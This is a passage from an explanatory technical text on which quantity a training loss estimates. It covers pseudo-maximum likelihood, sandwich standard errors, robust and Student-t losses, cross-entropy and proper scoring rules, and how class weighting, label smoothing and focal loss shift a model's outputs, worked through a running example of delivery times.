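where A and C depend only on the mean and B only on the target. This is Keynes's formula of 1911 in different notation. Keynes was concerned with one unknown quantity and a true error law, while the 1984 theorem covers a whole regression function and lets the law be false.

To see why it holds, let μ be the true conditional mean at some input. The expected log-likelihood of m there is

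A(m) + E[B(Y)] + C(m)μ

The true distribution affects this only through μ and a term that doesn't involve m, so the best m is the same as it would be if the targets came from the member of the family with mean μ. In that case the model would be correct and, by the KL inequality, the maximum would be at m = μ.

Because the maximum is at μ for every possible μ, A′(m) must equal −mC′(m). The log-likelihood of a single target u then has slope C′(m)(u − m), which is the prediction error times a weight. In each family, the weight is one over the noise model's variance when its mean is m.

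| Noise model | C(m) | A(m) | Weight C′(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ fixed | m/σ² | −m²/(2σ²) | 1/σ² |
| Poisson | log m | −m | 1/m |
| Gamma, shape k fixed | −k/m | −k log m | k/m² |
| Binomial, N trials | log(m/(N − m)) | N log(1 − m/N) | N/(m(N − m)) |

The multinomial distribution, which describes how many of N cases fall into each of several classes, has the same form with a vector of means, one per class. The gamma distribution with k = 1 is the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times.

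For the delivery times, the parts of the expected NLL that depend on m are

- Gaussian: (m − 28)²/(2σ²)
- Poisson: m − 28 log m
- exponential: log m + 28/m

Their derivatives are (m − 28)/σ², (m − 28)/m and (m − 28)/m², and each is zero only at m = 28. The Poisson model fits these data badly because it assumes that the variance equals the mean, 28, when the variance is actually 996. The exponential density is highest at zero minutes, when no delivery arrives. Despite these errors, both models still give an estimate of 28. The only restriction is that the family must allow the true mean, so a Poisson or gamma likelihood cannot be used for a target whose mean is negative.

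Economists applied this to counts. Suppose the number of orders in an hour is Poisson with mean exp(θx) × v, where v is the effect of something nobody recorded, such as a football match. If v averages one at every x, the conditional mean is still exp(θx), and maximizing an ordinary Poisson likelihood that ignores v gives a consistent estimate of θ. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods: Applications to Poisson Models*, showed that such models can be estimated consistently without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of v.

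### Why no other form will do

Conversely, a likelihood that recovers the mean under every possible noise distribution must have the form above. Two-valued data are enough to prove this, as they were in Gauss's argument of 1809.

Let s(u, m) be the slope of the log density in m. Pick any value a below m and any value b above it, and let the target equal a with probability (b − m)/(b − a) and b with probability (m − a)/(b − a). Its mean is then m. If the likelihood is to recover this mean, the expected slope must be zero there:

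(b − m) s(a, m) + (m − a) s(b, m) = 0

which rearranges to

s(a, m)/(a − m) = s(b, m)/(b − m)

Since b does not appear on the left side or a on the right, the ratio is the same for every target and can depend only on m. If we call it λ(m), then s(u, m) = λ(m)(u − m), and integrating over m gives A(m) + B(u) + C(m)u, where λ is the derivative of C.

In their later survey, Gourieroux and colleagues extend the condition from means to other quantities defined by an equation. The slope of the log-likelihood must equal the error in that equation times a factor that does not depend on the target. For quantiles, this gives a family of densities that includes an asymmetric version of the Laplace density.

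### Two likelihoods with other targets

The Laplace density fails the test because the slope of its logarithm depends only on the sign of u − m. Even when the noise isn't Laplace, maximum likelihood with this density estimates the median, which is 20 minutes for the deliveries, so the result misleads someone who wants the mean.

A Student-t likelihood has a less familiar target. Its density is proportional to

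(1 + (u − m)²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

where s is a scale and ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. The expected NLL is lowest where

E[(Y − m)/(νs² + (Y − m)²)] = 0

With ν = 3 and s = 10 minutes, νs² = 300. At m = 17.75, the four delivery times contribute −0.0086, 0.0022, 0.0054 and 0.0010 to this average, and they cancel. The model predicts about 17.7 minutes, which is not the mean, the median or the mode. As an error gets larger, the slope of the loss first grows and then shrinks, so one two-hour delivery, about 102 minutes from the prediction, has only about a third as much influence on it as one 30-minute delivery.

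The estimated quantity also depends on the scale, s. With s = 1 the prediction is 10.3 minutes, close to the mode. With s = 100 it is 25.9, because the denominators are then nearly equal and the equation is almost the one for the mean. Fitting the scale by maximum likelihood as well gives a scale of about 9.4 minutes for these data and leaves the prediction near 17.7. If the noise were symmetric, this would matter little, because a Student-t likelihood would normally estimate the centre of symmetry, which is both mean and median.

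The choice of likelihood also matters less when the inputs shift the target's distribution without changing its shape. Suppose every extra kilometre adds 3 minutes to a delivery and leaves the distribution of delivery times otherwise unchanged. The mean, the median and the Student-t prediction all rise by 3 minutes per kilometre, so all these likelihoods give the same slope and differ only in the intercept. Gourieroux and colleagues review a general theorem: if the errors are independent of the inputs and the model includes the right free intercept, any assumed error density gives consistent estimates of how the target responds to the inputs. The 1984 theorem covers data without that independence. If longer trips are also less predictable, the mean may rise by 3 minutes per kilometre while the median rises by 2, and the choice of likelihood determines which slope the model learns.

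### Precision

A likelihood can have the right target and still need more data than necessary to get near it. The size of the random error follows from a short calculation. Write s for the slope of the log-likelihood of one case, and s′ for the derivative of that slope. The fitted value m̂ makes the average slope zero, so expanding around the limit m* gives

0 ≈ average of s(m*) + (m̂ − m*) × average of s′(m*)

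The slopes at m* have mean zero, and the average of n independent ones has variance Var(s)/n. Hence

Var(m̂) ≈ Var(s) / (n × E[s′]²)

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because with several parameters Var(s) is a matrix multiplied on each side by the inverse of E[s′]. If the noise model is true, Var(s) equals −E[s′] and the formula reduces to the textbook one, 1/(n Var(s)).

For a constant mean and a likelihood from the 1984 family, the weight C′(m) appears squared in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves a variance of Var(Y)/n, which is correct because all these likelihoods estimate the mean by the sample average. For absolute error, the slope of the loss for each case is plus or minus one, and its variance at the median is one. The expected slope at a prediction a is 2P(Y ≤ a) − 1, as in Laplace's proof, and its derivative at the median is twice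 the density there. The variance of the sample median is therefore 1/(4n × density²).

| True noise | n × variance of mean | n × variance of median | Median ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | σ² | 1.57σ² | 1.57 |
| Student-t, ν = 3, scale s | 3s² | 1.85s² | 0.62 |
| Laplace, scale b | 2b² | b² | 0.50 |

For Gaussian noise the factor is π/2, so a firm that trains on absolute error needs about 157 cases to match the precision of squared error with 100. All three noise distributions are symmetric, so the two methods estimate the same number and differ only in precision. For the skewed delivery times, switching to a more precise loss would change the quantity being estimated.

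In a regression the weights generally do not cancel, because m varies from input to input. The most precise fit of a correctly specified mean weights each case by one over its true variance, which the analyst seldom knows. Gourieroux and colleagues suggest choosing the likelihood by the kind of target, with a Poisson likelihood for counts and an exponential one for durations. The choice only has to be roughly right about how the variance changes with the mean, and a bad choice makes the estimates less precise, but the fit still estimates the mean.

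Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, question the noise assumption behind InfoNCE, a loss that is rarely presented as a likelihood. InfoNCE is the standard loss in contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which of many images is an altered copy of a given one. It is an exact NLL if independent noise from the Gumbel distribution is added to each candidate's similarity score and the candidate with the highest total is chosen. But these scores cannot exceed 1. In one trained network, the estimated shape parameter for the upper tail of the scores was −0.39. A Gumbel tail has a shape parameter of zero, and a negative value indicates a finite upper limit. A modified loss that accounts for this limit gave consistently better results on five vision benchmarks. That fits the theory, although the modification also changes how strongly the hardest wrong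 candidates affect training, which could help for other reasons.

### Error bars

Statistical software usually computes standard errors from the textbook formula, which assumes the noise model is correct. Suppose the firm estimates the mean from 100 deliveries. The actual standard error is √(996/100), or 3.16 minutes. For the same estimate, the formula gives √(28/100) = 0.53 minutes under a Poisson model, which is six times too small, and 2.8 minutes under an exponential model.

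A Gaussian model with a fitted variance gives the right standard error for the mean but the wrong one for the variance. For the variance estimate of 996, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 141 and the sandwich gives 249, because the two-hour deliveries make the fourth moment much larger than a Gaussian's. *Asymptotic Efficiency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators Under Misspecified Models* (2012) uses White's Gaussian example to show that the two formulas can agree even when the model is false. For a Gaussian model, they agree whenever the true distribution's third and fourth central moments match the Gaussian's.

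The same problem affects hypothesis tests. White showed that the three standard ones (the Wald, Lagrange multiplier and likelihood ratio tests) are invalid when the model is false, and gave replacements that remain valid. He also used the two quantities in the sandwich formula, Var(s) and −E[s′], to test the model itself. They must be equal if the model is true, so a clear difference between their estimates is evidence that it is false.

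The sandwich describes random variation around θ*, so it gives a valid error bar for the projection but doesn't measure the projection's distance from the truth. Huch and Keane (2026) apply this distinction in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*. They train a network to approximate the probability that a shopper picks each product, which is otherwise slow to compute, and use the network's output as the likelihood. If the network's average error in the log-likelihood shrinks faster than 1/n, the estimates behave like those from the exact likelihood. If it doesn't, they treat the network as a false working model and use sandwich standard errors for its pseudo-true parameter.

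### Outliers

Squared error pulls the fit towards outlying observations, so a few bad records can ruin it. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, review earlier remedies for neural networks and propose a new one. One remedy, from 1996, assumes Cauchy noise, which is Student-t noise with one degree of freedom. It handles heavy tails but is less precise when most of the noise is light-tailed. Absolute error limits the influence of outlying targets but not of outlying inputs, such as a 2-kilometre trip recorded as 200 kilometres. Even a small share of such records can pull the whole fitted function towards them.

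Their own method replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance between distributions, which has a tuning parameter β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 it is ordinary maximum likelihood. With a Gaussian noise model and β above zero, each case's error enters the gradient with the weight

exp(−β(y − f(x))²/(2σ²))

which is close to one for small errors and practically zero for huge ones. The training alternates between updating the network and updating σ. Ghosh and Jana prove that the loss never rises from one round to the next and that any limit of the process is a stationary point, though not necessarily the best one. They also prove a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible, which means that almost half the data can be corrupt before the fit can go arbitrarily wrong. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero. In their simulations and on real data, the method gave more stable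 predictions than earlier robust training in most of the cases they tried.

The 50% guarantee assumes that the uncorrupted data follow the noise model. For the delivery times, with β = 0.5 and σ held at 10 minutes, the robust loss is lowest at about 17.2 minutes, and a two-hour delivery gets a weight of around 3 in a trillion. If the two-hour records are typing errors, 17.2 is a much better estimate than 28. But if they are real, because a bridge closes on one night in ten, the assumption fails, and a manager who uses 17.2 to plan 1,000 orders will budget 17,200 minutes of courier time for work that takes 28,000. The two cases can't be distinguished from the numbers alone, whatever the loss, so choosing the right estimate requires knowing how the records were produced.

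### When the model cannot represent the mean

The 1984 theorem assumes that the regression function can equal the true conditional mean. If it can't, the likelihoods in the table lead to different estimates, because they weight the errors at each input differently.

Suppose a delivery takes 12 minutes plus 4 minutes per kilometre on average, and trips of 1, 2 and 4 kilometres are equally common. The mean times are 16, 20 and 28 minutes. The model f = θx has no intercept, so it cannot match all three. Maximizing each likelihood sets the average of x × C′(θx) × (Y − θx) to zero, where C′(θx) is the weight. With Gaussian noise the weight is constant, and θ = (1×16 + 2×20 + 4×28)/(1 + 4 + 16) = 8. With Poisson noise the weight is 1/(θx), which cancels the x in front, and θ = (16 + 20 + 28)/(1 + 2 + 4) = 9.14. With exponential noise the weight is 1/(θx)², and θ is the average of the three times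 per kilometre, (16 + 10 + 7)/3 = 11.

| Distance | True mean | Gaussian | Poisson | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 16 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| 2 km | 20 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| 4 km | 28 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 44.0 |

The Gaussian fit weights a minute of error equally at every distance and does best on the long trips. The exponential fit scales errors by the predicted time, so it comes closest on the shortest trip and overshoots the longest by 16 minutes. The fitted θ also depends on which distances are common. If 80% of trips were 4 kilometres long and the rest split evenly, the Gaussian θ would fall from 8 to about 7.2, even though the mean time at each distance would not change.

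Once the model has an intercept, all three likelihoods give the same fit, 12 + 4x, however common each distance is. This gives a practical check on a regression model. If training has found the minimum for two likelihoods from the 1984 family, and their fits differ by more than sampling error can explain, the model cannot represent the conditional mean.

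## 1950 to 1993: cross-entropy and class probabilities

When the target is a class, such as late or on time, a model can output a probability for each class, and maximizing the likelihood then means minimizing cross-entropy. Meteorologists and statisticians had studied the same loss in the 1950s because they wanted a score that would reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities. Neural-network researchers connected the two lines of work around 1990.

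### The likelihood of a label

Take the customer who has 25 minutes to spare. Let t be 1 if the food comes too late and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the probability of lateness that the model outputs. The Bernoulli distribution gives probability q to t = 1 and 1 − q to t = 0. A single formula covers both cases, because one of the exponents is always zero:

p(t|x) = q^t × (1 − q)^(1−t)

Minus its logarithm is

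NLL = −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

which is binary cross-entropy. A late order costs −log q and a punctual one costs −log(1 − q). For a model that outputs 0.3, these are 1.20 and 0.36.

With K classes, let t_k be 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, writes the probability of the label as the product of the q_k^(t_k), which gives

NLL = −(t₁ log q₁ + t₂ log q₂ + … + t_K log q_K)

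For a single label, the loss includes only the term for the observed class. If n orders share the same input and n_k of them fall into class k, the counts follow a multinomial distribution. Its NLL is −(n₁ log q₁ + … + n_K log q_K) plus a term that doesn't depend on q, so summing the losses for the single labels leads to the same fit as treating the counts as one observation.

Every distribution over two outcomes is a Bernoulli distribution, so Bernoulli noise cannot have the wrong shape, as Gaussian noise can. The same holds for K classes with the categorical distribution. A classifier's likelihood can still be wrong if the function q(x) is not flexible enough to match the true probabilities or if the cases depend on one another. Cross-entropy also works for targets that are fractions, such as the share of an hour's orders that arrive late. The Bernoulli formula is then no longer a probability,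 but it belongs to the 1984 family of likelihoods, so maximizing it still estimates the mean.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a network computes weighted sums, which can be any real numbers, so the network needs a function that turns these scores into probabilities. For two classes this is the logistic sigmoid,

q = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

where a is the score. Solving for a gives a = log(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to a score of −0.847. For K classes the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

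q_k = e^(a_k) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_K))

The softmax turns scores of log 4, log 3, log 2 and log 1 into probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the four shares of the delivery times. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. With two classes, the probability of one class is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's.

Bishop derives the sigmoid and softmax from Bayes' theorem. If the activations in the last hidden layer have an exponential-family distribution within each class, and only one parameter of that distribution differs between classes, then the log odds are a weighted sum of the activations. This explains why a linear layer followed by a sigmoid is a natural design, but a flexible network doesn't need the assumption about distributions. Any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms, so the network only has to produce suitable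 scores.

Cross-entropy and these output functions combine into a very simple gradient. In terms of the score, the binary loss is log(1 + e^a) − ta, and its derivative is

e^a/(1 + e^a) − t = q − t

For the softmax, the loss is log(e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_K)) minus the score of the observed class, and its derivative with respect to a_k is q_k − t_k. In both cases the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. Of 100 orders of kind A, about 30 are late and 70 are punctual. Each late order raises the score in proportion to 1 − q, and each punctual order lowers it in proportion to q. These effects cancel when 30(1 − q) = 70q, which gives q = 0.3.

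With a sigmoid output, the gradient of squared error has an extra factor, because the chain rule multiplies 2(q − t) by the slope of the sigmoid, q(1 − q). If a network gives a probability of 0.999 that an order will be late and it arrives on time, the gradient of cross-entropy is 0.999, but that of squared error is only 0.002, so training with squared error barely corrects a badly wrong prediction. This may be why some early experiments on artificial problems found shorter training times with cross-entropy.

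### Rewarding honest forecasts

Weather services scored their forecasters, who could sometimes get a better score by announcing something other than what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) calls this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposes a score that gives forecasters no reason to do it. For each occasion, the squared differences between the forecast probability of each class and its outcome (1 if the class occurred, 0 if not) are added up over the classes. The average over all occasions is zero for perfect forecasts and two for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong.

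Brier tried the score on ten forecasts of rain, and it rained after three of them. The forecasts scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by giving a 30% chance of rain every time, which would have scored 0.42. A constant 20% would have scored 0.44. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, the forecasters were too confident. When they gave rain a probability of at least 80%, it rained only half the time.

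*Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good (reprinted as Good, 1992), suggests the logarithmic score as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and mentions a connection with information theory. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which equals the NLL of a label.

The connection with information theory also proves that the score works. As the last section showed, the expected NLL is a part that the model cannot affect plus a KL divergence. If the true probability of lateness is p, the split for a forecast q is

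−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The divergence is zero only at q = p, so the true class probability is the only minimiser. With p = 0.3 the entropy is 0.611. A forecast of 0.5 adds 0.082 and a forecast of 0.1 adds 0.154, which gives the 0.693 and 0.765 of the earlier example. No model that sees only the same inputs can have an expected loss below 0.611 on new orders of this kind, so a loss that stays at this level doesn't mean that training has failed.

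### Savage's description of all proper losses

A loss is proper if reporting the probabilities one actually believes minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of this property, in 1956. McCarthy also described all proper losses for a finite number of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage used proper losses as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

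With two outcomes, the description can be drawn as a graph. A forecaster who states q has loss L(q, 1) if the event happens and L(q, 0) if it doesn't. The expected loss is p L(q, 1) + (1 − p) L(q, 0), where p is the true probability, so plotting it against p gives a straight line. Let H(p) be the expected loss of an honest forecaster, who states p. If the loss is proper, no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, so the line for q never goes below the curve H, and it touches the curve at p = q. H therefore lies on or below all its tangents, which makes it concave.

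The construction also works in reverse. Draw any smooth concave curve H between 0 and 1, and take the tangent at q. Its heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are

L(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) and L(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

and these define a proper loss. It is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. The parabola H(p) = p(1 − p) gives L(q, 1) = (1 − q)² and L(q, 0) = q², which is squared error on 0/1 labels. (Brier's version adds up both classes, so for two classes it is twice as large.) The entropy gives −log q and −log(1 − q). There are as many proper losses as there are concave curves, and cross-entropy is the only one of the two here that is also the negative log-likelihood of the label.

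### Losses that find only the likelier class

A model trained with squared error learns the conditional mean. For a label that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, that mean is p, so the model learns the class probability.

For the same reason absolute error fails. The median of such a label is 0 when p is below one half and 1 when p is above it. The expected absolute error of an output q between 0 and 1 is

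p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

which is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. With p = 0.3 the best output is 0, and a forecaster scored this way would announce that the food will certainly come on time. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the equivalent score for continuous quantities, which pays forecasters the probability density they gave to the outcome and has an intuitive appeal.

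Hinge loss belongs to support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier in the 1990s. It labels the classes y = +1 and y = −1 and charges max(0, 1 − yf) for an output f, so a correct output costs nothing once it is at least one unit on the right side of zero. With a probability of 0.3 for the class +1, the expected loss for f between −1 and 1 is

0.3(1 − f) + 0.7(1 + f) = 1 + 0.4f

The expected hinge loss falls as f decreases to −1. Below −1 the second term is zero and the first keeps growing, so −1 is the minimiser, as it would be if the probability were 0.01. ETH Zurich's note *Population minimizers of different loss functions* contrasts this with the minimisers for squared error on the same labels, 2p − 1, and for the Bernoulli likelihood, the log odds. We can recover p from either of these but not from the hinge output.

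Between absolute error and squared error lies a whole family of losses, |t − q|^R. Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, showed that only R = 2 returns the probability. For R above 1, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(R−1))

so a power below 2 exaggerates the odds and a power above 2 shrinks them towards even.

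| Loss | True probability 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, squared error | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Fourth power of the error | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Power 1.5 of the error | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge (output from −1 to 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Every row identifies the same class as likelier, which is enough to minimise the number of wrong classifications. But when some mistakes are worse than others, the probability itself matters. In Bishop's example of medical screening, calling a tumour normal is much worse than the reverse, so a doctor may want to act on a probability of 5%. A hinge output doesn't give the doctor enough information to do this, because it can be −1 whether the probability is 5% or 45%.

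Hampshire and Pearlmutter also pointed out that a network can classify well without estimating probabilities well. They studied another group of objectives, "classification figures of merit", which reward the network for ranking the correct class above the others. With unlimited data, a network trained this way identifies the most likely class whenever that class's probability exceeds one half, but its outputs are not probabilities. Earlier experiments suggested that such networks can classify better when training data are scarce, although Hampshire and Pearlmutter did not consider those results conclusive.

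### Reading network outputs as probabilities

Richard Duda and Peter Hart published the link between squared error and class probabilities for two classes in a 1973 textbook, but neural-network researchers took some time to absorb it. From about 1987 several groups proposed cross-entropy as a training loss, and between 1989 and 1991 at least half a dozen papers gave new proofs that minimizing squared error on 0/1 targets yields class probabilities. Richard and Lippmann, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reviewed this work in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (1991). They gave short proofs for both losses and found that practitioners still understood the result poorly.

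If 60% of the cases with a given input belong to a class, the network should output 0.6 for that input. Many people who trained networks took such an output as a sign that the network needed more training, since its targets were all 0 or 1. Some trained the network more on examples it often misclassified. This changes the proportions of the classes at the inputs where they overlap, so the outputs move away from the true probabilities. Bishop repeated the warning five years later.

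To test the theory, Richard and Lippmann built two artificial problems with a single input and known class probabilities. The first had three classes, whose inputs came from Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different means. The second had two classes, each a mixture of two Gaussians, arranged so that the probability of class 1 falls, rises and falls again as the input increases. They drew 4,000 training samples per class and first trained three kinds of model with squared error: an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 24 nodes, a radial basis function network (whose hidden nodes respond to inputs near a centre) and a high-order polynomial network.

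All three models followed the true curves closely where inputs were common but did worse where they were rare. There, the radial basis outputs dropped to zero whatever the true probability was, and the polynomial outputs became erratic. This happened because the loss weights each input by how often it occurs, so a large error at a rare input hardly raises the average. The ordinary network's outputs added up to nearly one at every input, although nothing in its training required this.

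They then retrained the ordinary network with cross-entropy and with the softmax likelihood, and the estimates were about as accurate as before. Cross-entropy penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, but its estimates there were no better than those from squared error. The softmax likelihood had a slight advantage in one region of the two-class problem. Cutting the data to 1,000 samples per class, or the hidden layer to 4 nodes, made the estimates visibly worse. In the theory's terms, the first change increases statistical error and the second increases approximation error. Optimisation also mattered, because the good results depended on choosing the step size carefully for each loss.

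The test was easy because it had one input and thousands of samples, and Richard and Lippmann judged accuracy from plotted curves. The test still shows that an ordinary training procedure can reach the population minimiser on a curve with several bends. Researchers did not systematically measure the harder case of networks with many inputs and noisy, limited data until much later.

Richard and Lippmann also suggested checking that the average output for each class matches that class's share of the training data, which can be done even when the true probabilities are unknown. A network trained with cross-entropy should pass because its output layer normally has a free constant, and at the minimum the gradient for that constant, the sum of q − t over all cases, is zero. A model can pass this check and still be useless, for example if it outputs the overall class frequencies for every case.

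### The condition for estimating a mean

Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, asked which losses have this property in general. Their example is a set of 100 patients with the same symptom, of whom 90 have a certain disease. If a model trains on these ninety ones and ten zeros, does it output 0.9? For targets between 0 and 1 and a smooth loss, the answer is yes for every possible distribution exactly when the slope of the loss in the output q has the form

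slope = G(q) × (q − t)

where G is positive and does not depend on the target t.

The average of such a slope over the targets is zero only when the output equals their mean. The condition has the same form as the one in the 1984 theorem on likelihoods, and both proofs that it is necessary use two-valued targets, but Miller and colleagues did not require the loss to be a likelihood.

They then added the symmetry condition that swapping the labels 0 and 1 should not change the results, which requires G(q) = G(1 − q). The two simplest solutions are a constant G, which gives squared error, and G = 1/(q(1 − q)), which gives cross-entropy. Hampshire and Pearlmutter had reached an equivalent condition for 0/1 targets.

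When the model is too rigid to output the true mean everywhere, minimizing a loss of this kind still gives the closest fit to that mean, as measured by the loss itself. Replacing the ninety ones and ten zeros with a hundred targets of 0.9 would not change which model is best. This would no longer hold if the loss were the fourth power of the error.

A 1989 result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery review, lets us read the function G as a set of weights on decisions. Suppose a customer orders only if the probability of lateness is below some threshold c. If ordering a late meal costs 1 − c and not ordering a meal that would have been on time costs c, then c is the threshold that minimizes expected cost. Suppose also that there are customers with every threshold from 0 to 1, and all of them use the same forecast q. If the meal is late, the customers with thresholds above q have ordered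 it, and their total cost, with weight G(c) on threshold c, is the integral of (1 − c)G(c) from q to 1. With a constant G of 2 this is (1 − q)², and with G = 1/(c(1 − c)) it is −log q. A proper loss is therefore a weighted average of the costs of these decisions. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, and cross-entropy puts more weight on those near 0 and 1.

Two proper losses can therefore rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1, and one forecaster always states 0.01 and another 0.25. The first has the lower expected squared error, because its forecast is 0.09 from the true probability instead of 0.15. The second has the lower expected cross-entropy, with a divergence of 0.07 compared with 0.14, because the first forecaster misleads everyone whose threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.1. *Structured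 Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) adds that strictly proper losses share a population minimiser but can differ in accuracy on finite data, speed of optimisation and robustness to wrong labels.

### Common changes that move the target

Practitioners often alter cross-entropy or its labels. Many of these changes break Miller and colleagues' condition or change the mean of the labels, so the model no longer estimates the class probability. Short calculations show what it estimates instead for kind-A orders, whose true probability of lateness is 0.3.

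Class weighting multiplies the loss on one class, usually because that class is rare or important. If late orders have probability 0.3 and count threefold, the expected loss is −3 × 0.3 × log q − 0.7 × log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625. In general, a weight of w multiplies the odds by w. A classifier that calls an order late when q exceeds one half therefore does so when the true probability exceeds 1/(1 + w), here 0.25. That may be the intended decision, but showing a customer 0.5625 would overstate the 0.3 probability that the order is late.

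Label smoothing changes the targets instead, to discourage overconfidence. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), which attributes the method to Szegedy and colleagues in 2016, gives the observed class a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class a target of α/K, where K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and two classes, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. For a class with probability 0.3, the mean target is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, and cross-entropy leads to this mean. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes the method as mixing the labels with a uniform distribution, which smooths the conditional distribution that the model learns. This shift may bring a network's outputs closer to the true probabilities if the network is overconfident for other reasons, such as limited data, but with unlimited data and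 a flexible model it can only move them away from the true probabilities.

Labeling errors have a similar effect. If 30% of orders are late, and a clerk records 10% of late orders as punctual and 10% of punctual orders as late, the share recorded as late is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Label smoothing with α = 0.2 gives the same target when there are two classes.

| Change | Target for true probability p | At p = 0.3 | Recovering p from the output q |
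|---|---|---|---|
| Positives weighted by w = 3 | wp/(wp + 1 − p) | 0.5625 | q/(q + w(1 − q)) |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1, K = 2 | (1 − α)p + α/K | 0.32 | (q − α/K)/(1 − α) |
| Symmetric label errors, rate e = 0.1 | (1 − 2e)p + e | 0.34 | (q − e)/(1 − 2e) |

Using the last column requires knowing w, α or e. w and α are settings of the training program, but the error rate e usually has to be estimated.

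Research on wrong labels often sets a more modest goal. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls a loss noise-tolerant if the best classifier under noisy labels predicts the correct class as often as the best one under clean labels. With unlimited data and a flexible model, cross-entropy meets this standard under the 10% symmetric errors, because a true probability of 0.3 becomes 0.34, which is still below one half. One-sided errors are more harmful. If the clerk records 30% of late orders as punctual and makes no other errors, an order with a 0.6 probability of being late gets a target of 0.42, so both the probability and the predicted class are wrong.

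Some projects, such as *MSFA-Net* (2026), a network that identifies a rare type of old star from its spectrum, combine class weights with label smoothing. MSFA-Net's developers expect the combination to improve calibration and compensate for class imbalance, but these aims conflict. If smoothing of 0.1 comes first and a weight of 3 then multiplies the positive term, a true probability of 0.3 becomes an output of 0.585. The outputs can still rank the stars well, but they need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities.

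### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Changing the mix of training cases has the same effect as class weights. In Bishop's screening example tumours are rare, so a random sample with enough tumour images would have to be enormous. The developers can collect extra tumour images instead and correct the outputs afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class k given the image is proportional to the frequency of the class times the probability of such an image within the class. Only the first factor has changed, so

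corrected q_k ∝ q_k × (true share of class k)/(training share of class k)

and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one.

Suppose tumours make up half of the training images but 1% of the images in screening, and the network gives an image a 0.9 probability of tumour. Multiplying each class's probability by its share in screening and dividing by its share in training gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 for tumour and 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198 for normal. These sum to 0.216, so the corrected probability of tumour is 0.018/0.216, or about 8%. The network doesn't need retraining, and the true shares can come from records without any images, such as health statistics.

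Speech researchers used half of this correction around 1990. They divided a network's outputs by the frequencies of the speech sounds in the training data. The results were proportional to likelihoods, and the researchers combined them into scores for whole words. Richard and Lippmann report that this greatly reduced the word error rate.

The method assumes that the distribution of images within each class is the same in training and in use. If the extra tumour images come from a hospital that sees mostly advanced cases, and screening finds small, early tumours, then the probability of an image given its class has changed too, and adjusting the class frequencies can't correct for that.

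### Focal loss

Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, is a more recent change to cross-entropy. It multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks when the model is already confident in the correct class:

loss = −(1 − q)^γ × log q

Here q is the probability given to the observed class, and γ is usually around 2. The purpose is to keep a huge number of easy cases from dominating training.

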